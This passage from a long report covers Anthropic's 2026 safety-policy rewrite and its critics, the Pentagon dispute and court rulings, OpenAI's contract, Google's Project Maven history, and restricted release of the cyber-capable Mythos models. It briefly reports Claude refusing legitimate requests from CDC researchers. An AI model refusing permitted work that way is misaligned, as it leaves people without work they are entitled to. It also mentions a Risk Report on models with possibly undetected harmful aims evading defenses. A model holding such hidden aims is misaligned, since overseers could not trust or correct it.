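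The second reason was political, as Anthropic had hoped governments would turn voluntary frameworks into binding rules. California and New York had passed laws requiring companies to publish frameworks, but the federal government was more interested in competitiveness and growth. Critics replied that Anthropic could have done more to change this. Williams and Freund thought its lobbying for regulation fell short of what its own argument called for, and Mowshowitz complained that its leaders rarely said in public how serious the situation was.

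Finally, Anthropic said that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Karnofsky wrote that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the most dangerous capabilities within two years. He saw no way to protect a model from state hackers by then without pausing, potentially for years, or prioritizing security so far above everything else that the effect would be much the same.

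Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that they were easy to meet. It said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Loose definitions would also have been much harder for outsiders to notice than a public rewrite.

### The reward for not declaring a threshold

Karnofsky also objected that the old policy discouraged honest risk assessment. Suppose Anthropic's testers get mixed results on a new model. If they conclude that it has crossed the threshold, the company stops for two years while its rivals continue. People will look much harder for flaws in that conclusion than in one that lets the company carry on, so the more convenient conclusion can prevail without anyone lying. Karnofsky expected staff to write more honest Risk Reports once a frank answer no longer had such drastic consequences.

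This describes the problem well but doesn't show that removing the commitment to pause was the best solution. Any safety rule that burdens a company creates the same temptation. The owners of a food factory that must close after a failed inspection want to pass, so the inspector usually works for someone else. Anthropic removed the commitment to pause and left its own staff in charge of assessing its models. The temptation also remains, because declaring that a model can automate AI research may still lead to an outside review or a delay.

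Removing the thresholds also removes the warning that an announced pause would have given. Chris Painter, of the AI testing nonprofit METR, liked the new reports but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

### When pausing would make the world less safe

Anthropic's main argument was that pausing alone could increase the total risk. It wrote that if it stopped while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and it would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. It added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

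To test the argument with invented numbers, suppose a cautious developer's models have a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, its rival's have a 5% chance, and the two chances are independent. The probability that neither causes a catastrophe is 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%, so the total risk is 6.9%.

If the cautious developer pauses and its own risk falls to zero, only the rival's risk remains. If that risk stays at 5%, the world is safer than before. Pausing makes the world less safe only if it raises the rival's risk above 6.9%, an increase of more than a third.

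The break-even point depends on the starting risks:

| Cautious developer's risk | Rivals' risk | Total if everyone continues | Pausing backfires if each rival's risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | One rival at 5% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 2% | One rival at 5% | 6.9% | 6.9% |
| 10% | One rival at 5% | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2% | Three rivals at 5% each | 16.0% | 5.6% |

A developer whose models are very safe has a good case for continuing development, because even a small change in its rival's behavior would outweigh the risk it removes by stopping. The case gets weaker as its own models become more dangerous, which is when a pause would matter most. If its models carry a 10% risk, its rival's risk would have to almost triple to justify continuing.

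The argument is stronger with several rivals, because a pause that made three companies slightly less careful could do more harm than good. The dangers may also overlap, for example if both developers' models would fail in the same way. The total risk would then be below 6.9%, and a smaller increase in the rival's risk would make the pause backfire.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended continuing in a situation where others go ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". But in the first example, the cautious developer adds 1.9 percentage points of risk. It would add none only if any catastrophe its models could cause would happen anyway because of its rivals' models.

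Version 3.0 doesn't estimate how much a pause would increase the danger from rivals, if at all. Customers who leave a paused developer could fund a careless rival's next model. Karnofsky thought that some companies close behind Anthropic would treat a pause as an opportunity, and that it would probably help them recruit and raise money. A pause could also make a rival safer, because a company that no longer fears being overtaken can spend another month on testing. A government might also be convinced that the danger is real if it saw a company accept the cost of stopping, although Karnofsky expected that in the politics of early 2026 a pause would only make Anthropic look alarmist.

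Researchers could look for evidence in past delays by checking whether a rival shortened its tests, brought forward a launch or weakened its filters after another developer held back, and whether outside testers then found the rival's models more dangerous. Sales data could show whether customers had moved to a less careful company or a more careful one. When Anthropic held back Claude in 2022, OpenAI launched ChatGPT anyway. Anthropic's restraint therefore didn't prevent a race, but this doesn't show that OpenAI took less care because of it. The delays of late 2026 may be more informative. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes one of them, a pause in general releases.

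### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people outside Anthropic had understood the RSP as a firm promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even when it was tempted to break it. He also pointed to a public exchange in which a critic wrote that the first version of the RSP did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant that the policy stated the conditions clearly, not that Anthropic would never change them.

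Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and agrees that Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he thinks the company should never have published it, and that people who break a promise should be held accountable even when breaking it is sensible.

Karnofsky replied that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text had specifically said it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. He added that a voluntary pause had never been a main goal for him, and that he had seen few specific examples of who promised what, or of people who made important plans because of those promises. Habryka accepts that Karnofsky himself had been consistent about this.

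Thomas conceded more, saying that much of the original text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, had made the commitments seem far more "ironclad" than they turned out to be, and that this showed poor judgment, including his own. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, suggested that Anthropic had used the commitments to recruit people who cared about safety, Thomas agreed that they had played some role. His account is especially credible because he still works for Anthropic and thinks the new policy is better. The company seems to have followed the literal terms of a document it could always amend, while benefiting from a stronger promise that its staff made on its behalf.

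Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for admitting the change before it had a model to release under the new rules. But he argued that the company had made its later promises less valuable. Anthropic employees had already told people, for example, that the company would not push forward the frontier of AI capability, and it now had some of the most capable models in the world. He wanted Anthropic to say that it "intends" to do things instead of saying that it is "committed" to them.

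Mowshowitz also found Karnofsky's defense circular. Karnofsky presented the tendency to treat the RSP as a set of hard commitments as one more reason to get rid of them. In Mowshowitz's view, the commitments had worked because breaking them could anger the public. No court could enforce the RSP, so the main consequence of breaking it was a loss of trust. Without that risk, a company would have had little reason to build the ASL-3 filters so carefully.

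The loss of trust also affects the new policy, because Anthropic's promise to match careful rivals is useful only if those rivals believe it enough to give up sales. Mowshowitz said he would publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever took a long pause that materially hurt the company.

### GovAI's assessment

Williams and Freund first reacted rather negatively to version 3.0, but they became more positive as they studied it. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise to pause and do so, which would make it fall behind. It could keep the promise but use the escape clause, which would tempt it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the last option, partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause.

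They also noted that Anthropic had given up stronger safeguards it had promised for the future, without weakening any already in place. Users were therefore no less protected in March 2026 than in January, but the public had lost some assurance about later models.

Their main concern about the new documents was that Anthropic would be "grading its own homework", because it sets the goals, judges whether it has met them and decides what to remove from the public reports. Karnofsky accepted that little in the RSP's text ensures good reports. He hoped the quality of the first ones would put pressure on Anthropic to maintain the standard and on other companies to match it. He also defended requiring outside review only at a very high level of capability. He called such reviews high-stakes and experimental, and argued that the commitment pushes Anthropic to practice now and shows potential reviewers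 that there will be demand for their work.

That explains why Anthropic didn't require full reviews immediately, but it could have made less demanding commitments. Williams and Freund suggested setting a minimum number of staff or a minimum budget for the Roadmap's goals, and requiring board approval before releasing any model above a certain capability. Neither depends on what rivals do, so the collective action problem doesn't justify leaving them out.

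### Revisions and results since February 2026

Anthropic revised the policy four times between April and July. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists the changes.

In April, the company said it remained free to pause even when none of its promises required it to. In the July text, it wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases to make its models safer, but this does not oblige it to pause. Anthropic also gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. This was an improvement because the company's executives can no longer avoid a review by deciding that a model falls below the threshold.

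Anthropic also changed the thresholds. Under version 3.0, a model reached the level for new chemical and biological weapons if it could significantly help an expert-backed team. Since May, it has to be able to replace scarce specialists whom such a team would otherwise need to recruit, so a model that is very helpful but can't replace them no longer qualifies. Anthropic also lowered the scale of harm that counts, from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable with it, which makes the level easier to reach.

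The threshold for automated AI research has been even harder to define. In July, Anthropic decided that a model crosses it if it replaces the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost or helps to double the overall rate of AI progress. AI that did more and more of the research but only made up for a slowdown elsewhere would not meet the second test. This makes some sense because Anthropic wants to catch the point at which AI improvements start to speed up further improvements. But the duty to delay when Anthropic has a clear lead and the automatic outside review both begin only at this threshold, so each change in the definition also changes when they apply.

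The July revision required Anthropic to disclose when it has removed material from a public report. It also reduced who must see the full version, from all staff with regular clearance under version 3.0 to at least 200 people. Anthropic said that some of the information was too sensitive to circulate widely as the company grew. As a result, fewer employees can notice if the public version leaves out something important.

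Anthropic has met several of its Roadmap goals. By 2 April it had met two fairly easy ones by launching its experimental security projects and finishing an internal report on how changing the way it keeps data could improve its safeguards. It then replaced the security goal with more detailed ones. A harder goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do this. In February, Anthropic had only moderate confidence that it could meet this goal. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it did so with an automated system on 6 October, almost three months early. This suggests that a goal can speed up safety work without a threat to stop development, although Anthropic itself compared the system with the outsiders.

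The company published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 and another in August. The August edition, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have undetected, severe harmful aims that run through all their behavior. But if they did, Anthropic considers it only "somewhat likely" that its defenses would prevent a catastrophe. It published this two months before filing to sell shares, which it would hardly have done if it wanted only to reassure investors. The report also includes Claude's review of the assessment, which is no substitute for a review by an outside expert. Anthropic had begun trial outside reviews by February, before any of its models required one.

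Williams and Freund worried that other developers would treat version 3.0 as permission to weaken their own frameworks without publishing anything comparable. The clauses at OpenAI, Google and Meta that take account of rivals all date from early 2025, before version 3.0, so they are not examples of this. Anthropic's broader escape clause is older still and may have encouraged those companies to add theirs. It is still unclear whether any company has lowered its commitments because of version 3.0.

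## Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms, compared with Google's exit from Project Maven

On 24 February 2026, the day Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to let the Pentagon (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to allow two uses, and Hegseth responded by trying to cut the company out of the military's supply chain.

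Google had faced a milder version of this conflict in 2018, when its employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon program for analyzing drone footage. Google left the program, lost little by doing so, and promised not to build weapons. That promise stayed in its written policy for less than seven years.

### The two uses Anthropic would not permit

Anthropic had no general objection to military work. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic set looser rules for military users than for ordinary customers, and allowed them to use Claude in offensive cyber operations, for example. But it always prohibited two things,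 which Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, explained:

- *Mass domestic surveillance.* The US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei warned that AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. He thought this was wrong even where it was legal, because the law had not caught up with the technology.
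- *Fully autonomous weapons.* These select and attack targets without a person involved. Amodei accepted that they might one day be critical to national defense, but said that current models weren't reliable enough to control them. He had offered to help the Pentagon with research on reliability, and it had not accepted.

A more reliable model could end Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons. It would only make the objection to surveillance stronger.

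Anthropic could not technically enforce either limit, because it could not see what military users asked Claude or block their requests. The Pentagon could have exceeded the limits without Anthropic finding out, so the two sides were arguing about what Anthropic would permit in writing.

### From the first demand to the deadline

In the autumn of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the military's internal AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons.

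From 4 December Amodei exchanged emails and draft wording with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services, which left Michael less room to compromise. On 15 January Amodei sent Michael a detailed explanation of the limits he proposed, which he said came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail. Amodei also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

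By then the argument was spreading to the press, and Amodei added to it with a long essay in January and a New York Times interview in February. On 24 February, Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, that none had ever raised such concerns, and that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday, 27 February. If it still refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defense, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

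Amodei publicly replied on Thursday that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He pointed out that the threats were contradictory, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential.

President Trump acted before the deadline. At 3:47 p.m. on Friday he ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon that night.

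The talks continued even then. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, and the next morning Michael emailed Amodei, "I think we are very close here." They never reached an agreement, but the email suggests that only a small disagreement over wording remained.

### What the designation forbids, and to whom

A supply chain risk designation lets the military exclude a supplier whose products could endanger its systems. Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company. In his post on X, Hegseth went well beyond excluding Claude from military systems and said that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with Anthropic. Read literally, his statement would have barred a company that sold boots to the Army from using Claude for its payroll. Lin later ruled that Hegseth had no authority to order such a boycott.

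The formal designation was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, argued that it applied only when a contractor used Claude as a direct part of a Pentagon contract, so a boot supplier could keep using payroll software that runs on Claude. Contractors don't have to remove Claude unless a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* still advises defense contractors to treat the designation as an active requirement and to look for indirect uses of Anthropic's models, so some will presumably stop using Claude before they are told to.

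Hegseth used two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: unlawful | 25 September 2026: lawful, by two votes to one |
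| Position in late November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks it | In force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

### Why two courts disagreed

Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March. Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, but on 8 April the appeals court refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with how the military obtained AI during a war.

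In August Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it in public. She also ruled that the government had denied the company due process by giving it no chance to respond first, and that Anthropic did not meet Section 3252's definition of a supply chain risk. The Pentagon had worked with the same restrictions for two years. It had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and nobody there had called the company a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press. The government based its whole rationale on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not access, alter or shut down a model it had already delivered, and the government did not rebut that evidence.

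The D.C. Circuit majority, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, concluded that FASCSA requires no hostile intent, and asked only whether Hegseth's concern was reasonable. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), they relied on evidence that Claude had refused to answer researchers at one agency and that Anthropic had said a potential military operation would violate its terms. They also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented because she thought FASCSA requires malicious intent.

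The incidents look less serious in Lin's order. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had helped to fix the problem. Lin described one case involving military operations, in which an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned Claude's use in a conversation with a software vendor. Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection. These incidents are weak grounds for suspecting sabotage but better grounds for worrying that a model might refuse a legitimate request at a bad moment, and that worry was enough under the majority's reading of FASCSA.

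On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). The National Law Review notes that if the September ruling stands, the government could use FASCSA against any American supplier whose restrictions conflict with what it wants to do. Other developers would then know that if they refuse a Pentagon contract, they could also lose sales to defense contractors.

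### The cost to Anthropic and the support it received

Anthropic told the California court that the full set of measures could reduce its revenue from defense contractors and related clients by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a rival's model for its non-defense work with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told the court that their members had seen contracts terminated and partnerships frozen.

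By October, Anthropic was describing the dispute to investors mainly as a risk to its reputation. It warned in its prospectus that the dispute could cause "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ended (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*). Customers might delay purchases, choose another supplier or ask for extra protection in their contracts.

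Anthropic's overall sales and number of large customers still grew enormously. The government argued that the company's rising valuation showed it had suffered little harm. Lin replied that her injunction had prevented the worst effects since March, so nobody knows what a full boycott would have done.

Anthropic also had broad support. Retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google filed briefs on its side in Washington, as did civil liberties groups including the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says the institute filed the only brief in favor of the government. People who file briefs aren't a representative sample of the public, but Claude also became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store on the weekend after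 Trump's order. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter urging their companies to hold the same limits.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's two limits and has a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. But it accepted the general permission Anthropic had refused. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes contract passages that let the Pentagon use the company's models "for all lawful purposes", subject to conditions.

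OpenAI's condition on weapons is narrower than Anthropic's. The Pentagon may not let OpenAI's models independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control", so the condition doesn't apply to a weapon for which nothing requires human control. The contract also cites a Pentagon directive from January 2023, which calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the Pentagon must follow today's laws and policies even if they later change, but the weapons directive is the only policy named in the published passages with a date that would fix its version.

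OpenAI's original contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. That did not rule out analyzing data the government had bought legally, the example Amodei had used. Critics objected within hours. Altman conceded that OpenAI had rushed the announcement and that it looked "opportunistic and sloppy". On 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon added wording that prohibits intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with purchased data. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

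The new wording fixed the most obvious gap, but it covers only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance. Anthropic had also worried that an AI system would collect more about Americans than its user intended. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned a few days later and said that surveillance and autonomous weapons had deserved more deliberation. Amodei was harsher, calling OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He apologized for the memo's tone after it leaked.

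OpenAI may be better placed than Anthropic to notice a violation. It supplies its models only through the cloud, runs its own filters on them, and has security-cleared engineers working alongside the military. It can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. OpenAI argues that a cloud-only model can't power a fully autonomous weapon, because such a weapon would need the model on board. But a weapon with a reliable data connection might not need that.

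Filters also can't reliably identify a user's purpose. An analyst who asks a model to match phone records to a list of names might be looking for foreign spies or for people who attended a protest, and the request could look the same either way. If a filter did catch misuse, OpenAI's cleared staff would know, but the public probably wouldn't because the work is classified.

OpenAI's arrangement also casts doubt on the Pentagon's stated fear of Anthropic. Michael had warned that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, but Anthropic had no means of doing so. OpenAI runs and updates live filters on the models the military uses, so it has more power to interfere than Anthropic had. The Pentagon accepted this from OpenAI, which had agreed to "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon seems to have cared more about who had the final say over permitted uses than about technical control.

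Engadget's *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Defense Department* quotes Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, as saying that OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the same "compromise that Anthropic was offered, and rejected". OpenAI says it doesn't know why Anthropic couldn't agree. It asked the Pentagon to offer its terms to every developer and told the government that it opposed the designation.

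### The case for letting the government decide

The Pentagon's best argument concerns democratic accountability more than sabotage. Voters choose the president, and Congress writes the laws and funds the military, but Dario Amodei was not elected. The America First Policy Institute argues that accountable officials must make decisions about war, and that any supplier able to withhold or restrict critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm. If every supplier added its own rules, an officer planning an operation might have to check the terms of a dozen software companies. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the limits. If so, that would have been a bad arrangement for a military at war.

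Anthropic accepted much of this. Amodei wrote that the Pentagon makes military decisions and that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He distinguished between overruling a commander and declining in advance to sell a product for a certain use, which companies do routinely. Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons was also a manufacturer's opinion about what its product could safely do. Elected officials have no special authority on that question, though they may decide to accept the risk.

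The argument from democracy is harder to dismiss on surveillance, where Amodei wanted to forbid something he admitted was partly legal. If the law is out of date, Congress should change it. But a practice can be lawful without elected legislators having considered and approved it. Congress never voted on whether AI should assemble purchased data into profiles of millions of Americans, and the Pentagon writes some of the policies that govern its own conduct.

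Even if the Pentagon is right about who should decide, that only justifies switching to another supplier, which Lin said it was free to do and Amodei had offered to help with. The government also has a reasonable case for some control over what the Pentagon's contractors use, because if one builds Claude into a targeting system, the Pentagon inherits Anthropic's restrictions without having chosen them. But that doesn't explain why the Treasury or the housing finance regulator also had to stop using Claude.

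The government's behavior weakened its case. The Pentagon used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). By April, other officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's new cybersecurity model. In a November interview quoted in the same article, Michael said Anthropic's terms also prohibited battlefield management and weapons development. This does not match the court record, in which Anthropic had offered to drop every restriction except its two limits.

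### Google and Project Maven

Google's software for Project Maven helped analysts identify objects in drone footage. After Gizmodo reported on the work in March 2018, more than 4,000 employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019.

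A week later, Google published a set of AI principles. It promised not to develop weapons, or surveillance technology that violated internationally accepted norms, but said it would continue to work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training. Google completed the Maven contract and didn't renew it, and the Pentagon didn't retaliate. The contract was reportedly worth about $9 million, which was small for a company with more than $110 billion in annual revenue, although some at Google had hoped it would lead to much larger ones. Anthropic, by contrast, wanted to keep the Pentagon as a customer but refused to allow two uses of its AI.

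Project Maven continued without Google. The data analysis company Palantir took over much of the work, and in 2024 it won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project. The Pentagon raised that limit to about $1.3 billion the following year. Google's employees had gotten their company out of the program, but they hadn't stopped the military from using AI to analyze drone footage, and any delay was short.

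On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list of applications it had promised not to pursue, including weapons. Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. Google instead promised human oversight and respect for "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". That December the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini as its first model.

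Nobody outside Google could enforce the pledge, and the employees who had won it had lost influence. In 2024 Google fired about 50 employees after protests against a contract with the Israeli government. Competition had also grown. In 2018 Google gave up a small contract in a field where it had few serious rivals, but by 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were also selling AI to the military.

### What a refusal can and cannot achieve

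Anthropic could afford to lose the contract. The agreement was worth up to $200 million over two years, or at most $25 million a quarter, which is about 0.2% of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Amodei says that Anthropic had already given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party. The punishment put far more revenue at risk than the contract was worth, since a loss of even $2 billion would be 20 times what the agreement could bring in each year. A start-up that sold mainly to defense contractors would probably have had to accept the Pentagon's terms.

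Anthropic's narrow limits also helped. The company could truthfully say that it supported the military, which made it easier for retired officers to defend it and harder to portray it as hostile. Google's promise not to build weapons was much broader and harder to apply, because drone footage can help to rescue people or to kill them. But Anthropic's limits also prevent less. They allowed the military to use Claude to plan wartime operations, which many people who admired the refusal may not have realized.

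The courts gave Anthropic time but only limited protection. Lin could stop the government from punishing the company for its speech, but she couldn't make the Pentagon buy Claude or accept Anthropic's terms. Her finding of retaliation also depended on Anthropic having argued in public. A company that had refused only in private could still have challenged the lack of due process and the misuse of Section 3252, but its free-speech claim would have been much weaker.

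By late November, nine months after the deadline, Anthropic still had both limits in place, but it could not control how the Pentagon used other companies' models. If Claude is too unreliable to choose targets, withholding it prevents Claude's mistakes, but the military can still use another model and risk its mistakes. Nor does withholding Claude protect Americans if the government uses another model to compile profiles of them from purchased location data.

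The refusal may still have improved the terms that a rival accepted. Anthropic had made purchased data a public issue, and OpenAI obtained explicit wording on it four days after Amodei's statement. OpenAI might have done this anyway, but it had announced the contract without that wording. Anthropic would have had more influence if its rivals had refused to sign until the Pentagon accepted the same limits, because Hegseth could not have told Amodei that he had other vendors. But even a united industry could only have withheld its own products. Congress would have to restrict the surveillance itself to stop the government from building such profiles with its own system.

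## Restricted release: Claude Mythos, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, 2026

While Anthropic was arguing with the Pentagon over how it could use Claude, the company was also deciding which customers should get its next model. Claude Mythos Preview could find serious flaws in widely used software, and in April 2026 Anthropic released it only to organizations it had chosen. OpenAI and Google also restricted launches that autumn, though for days rather than months. Each developer delayed some sales so that people who defend software could start work before everyone else had the model.

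### GPT-2's staged release in 2019

OpenAI had tried something similar with GPT-2, a language model that could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs. In February 2019 it said it would not release the full model, because people might use it to mass-produce misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a small version with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), then versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In the meantime OpenAI shared larger versions with a few research groups, which studied possible misuse and ways to detect machine-written text.

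Many researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some called the announcement a publicity stunt. In August, two recent graduates of Brown University published their own copy of the full model and estimated that training it cost about $50,000. When OpenAI released the original three months later, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

OpenAI may still have been right to wait, since nobody knew in February how useful GPT-2 would be to a propagandist, and the nine-month delay cost the company little because it wasn't yet selling its models. But the copy showed that a developer can only withhold a capability until somebody else reproduces it. GPT-2 also made later warnings easier to dismiss. A post on the technology blog Tech Trenches treats the warnings about Mythos as a repeat of those about GPT-2, and points out that Amodei led the research team that built GPT-2.

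### Why Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview

Mythos Preview's skill at security work came from general training in coding, reasoning and acting autonomously, not from training for security, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A model with the skill to change a large program can also find ways to break it. Anthropic said in its 7 April announcement, quoted by Willison, that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were "zero-days", flaws that the software's makers don't know about and so have had no time to fix.

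Mythos had already found the flaws, and the companies responsible for the software could check them, whereas critics of the GPT-2 decision could call the danger hypothetical.

Anthropic had no filter that could reliably stop attackers without also stopping defenders, so filtering could not replace restricting the model. Attackers and defenders ask for much the same thing. A bank's security engineer and a thief both want to know where the bank's software is weak, and both may want a working exploit, meaning code that uses a flaw to break in. The engineer needs the exploit to prove that the flaw is real and urgent.

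Anthropic therefore set up a program for defenders. Its *Project Glasswing* lists 11 other launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic charged $25 per million input tokens (pieces of words) and $125 per million output tokens. It also promised up to $100 million in credits toward those charges and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

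Anthropic probably earned little cash from the program at first because so many credits were available. The credits were worth less than 1% of its revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and they cost it less than their face value because it paid only for the computing. In return, some of the world's largest software buyers gave it detailed reports on how its model worked in practice.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that the partners had identified more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Anthropic also added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries to the project, all of which first had to meet the company's security requirements. By then, finding flaws was faster than fixing them, because people still had to verify each one, report it to the software's maintainers, and write and distribute a fix.

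### Two versions of one model

Anthropic also wrote on 2 June that it had not yet built safeguards strong enough to release Mythos-level models to everyone, and that to its knowledge no other developer had either. Within ten days it had launched Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-level model with safeguards that block or limit its help in risky areas. It gave Mythos 5, which lacks those limits, to a small group of vetted partners. Anthropic may have been close to finishing the safeguards on 2 June, but readers had little reason to expect a release so soon.

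The company has kept this arrangement since. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, are the same underlying model. A programmer building a website can buy Fable, but a security team has to apply for Mythos through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, and biologists through a separate program. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to check for misuse. Prices for Mythos 5.2 start at $8 for a million tokens of input and $40 for a million of output, about a third of what Mythos Preview cost in April.

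The separation between restricted and public models depends more and more on filters. In Anthropic's own results on one cybersecurity test, Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, an ordinary commercial model, scored 67.6% with its safeguards switched off. Anthropic therefore now sells the public a model that appears at least as good at hacking as one it recently reserved for vetted organizations. If the filters on Opus 5.5 fail, restricting Mythos 5.1 no longer provides much protection.

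The US government initially objected even to the filtered version. On 12 June the Trump administration, citing security concerns, used export controls to make Anthropic suspend both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later both were still offline and Anthropic had no return date, according to AInauten's *Anthropic’s Mythos mess is only getting worse*. The government eventually lifted the controls on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored it for a set of US organizations.

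### What the restriction cost Anthropic

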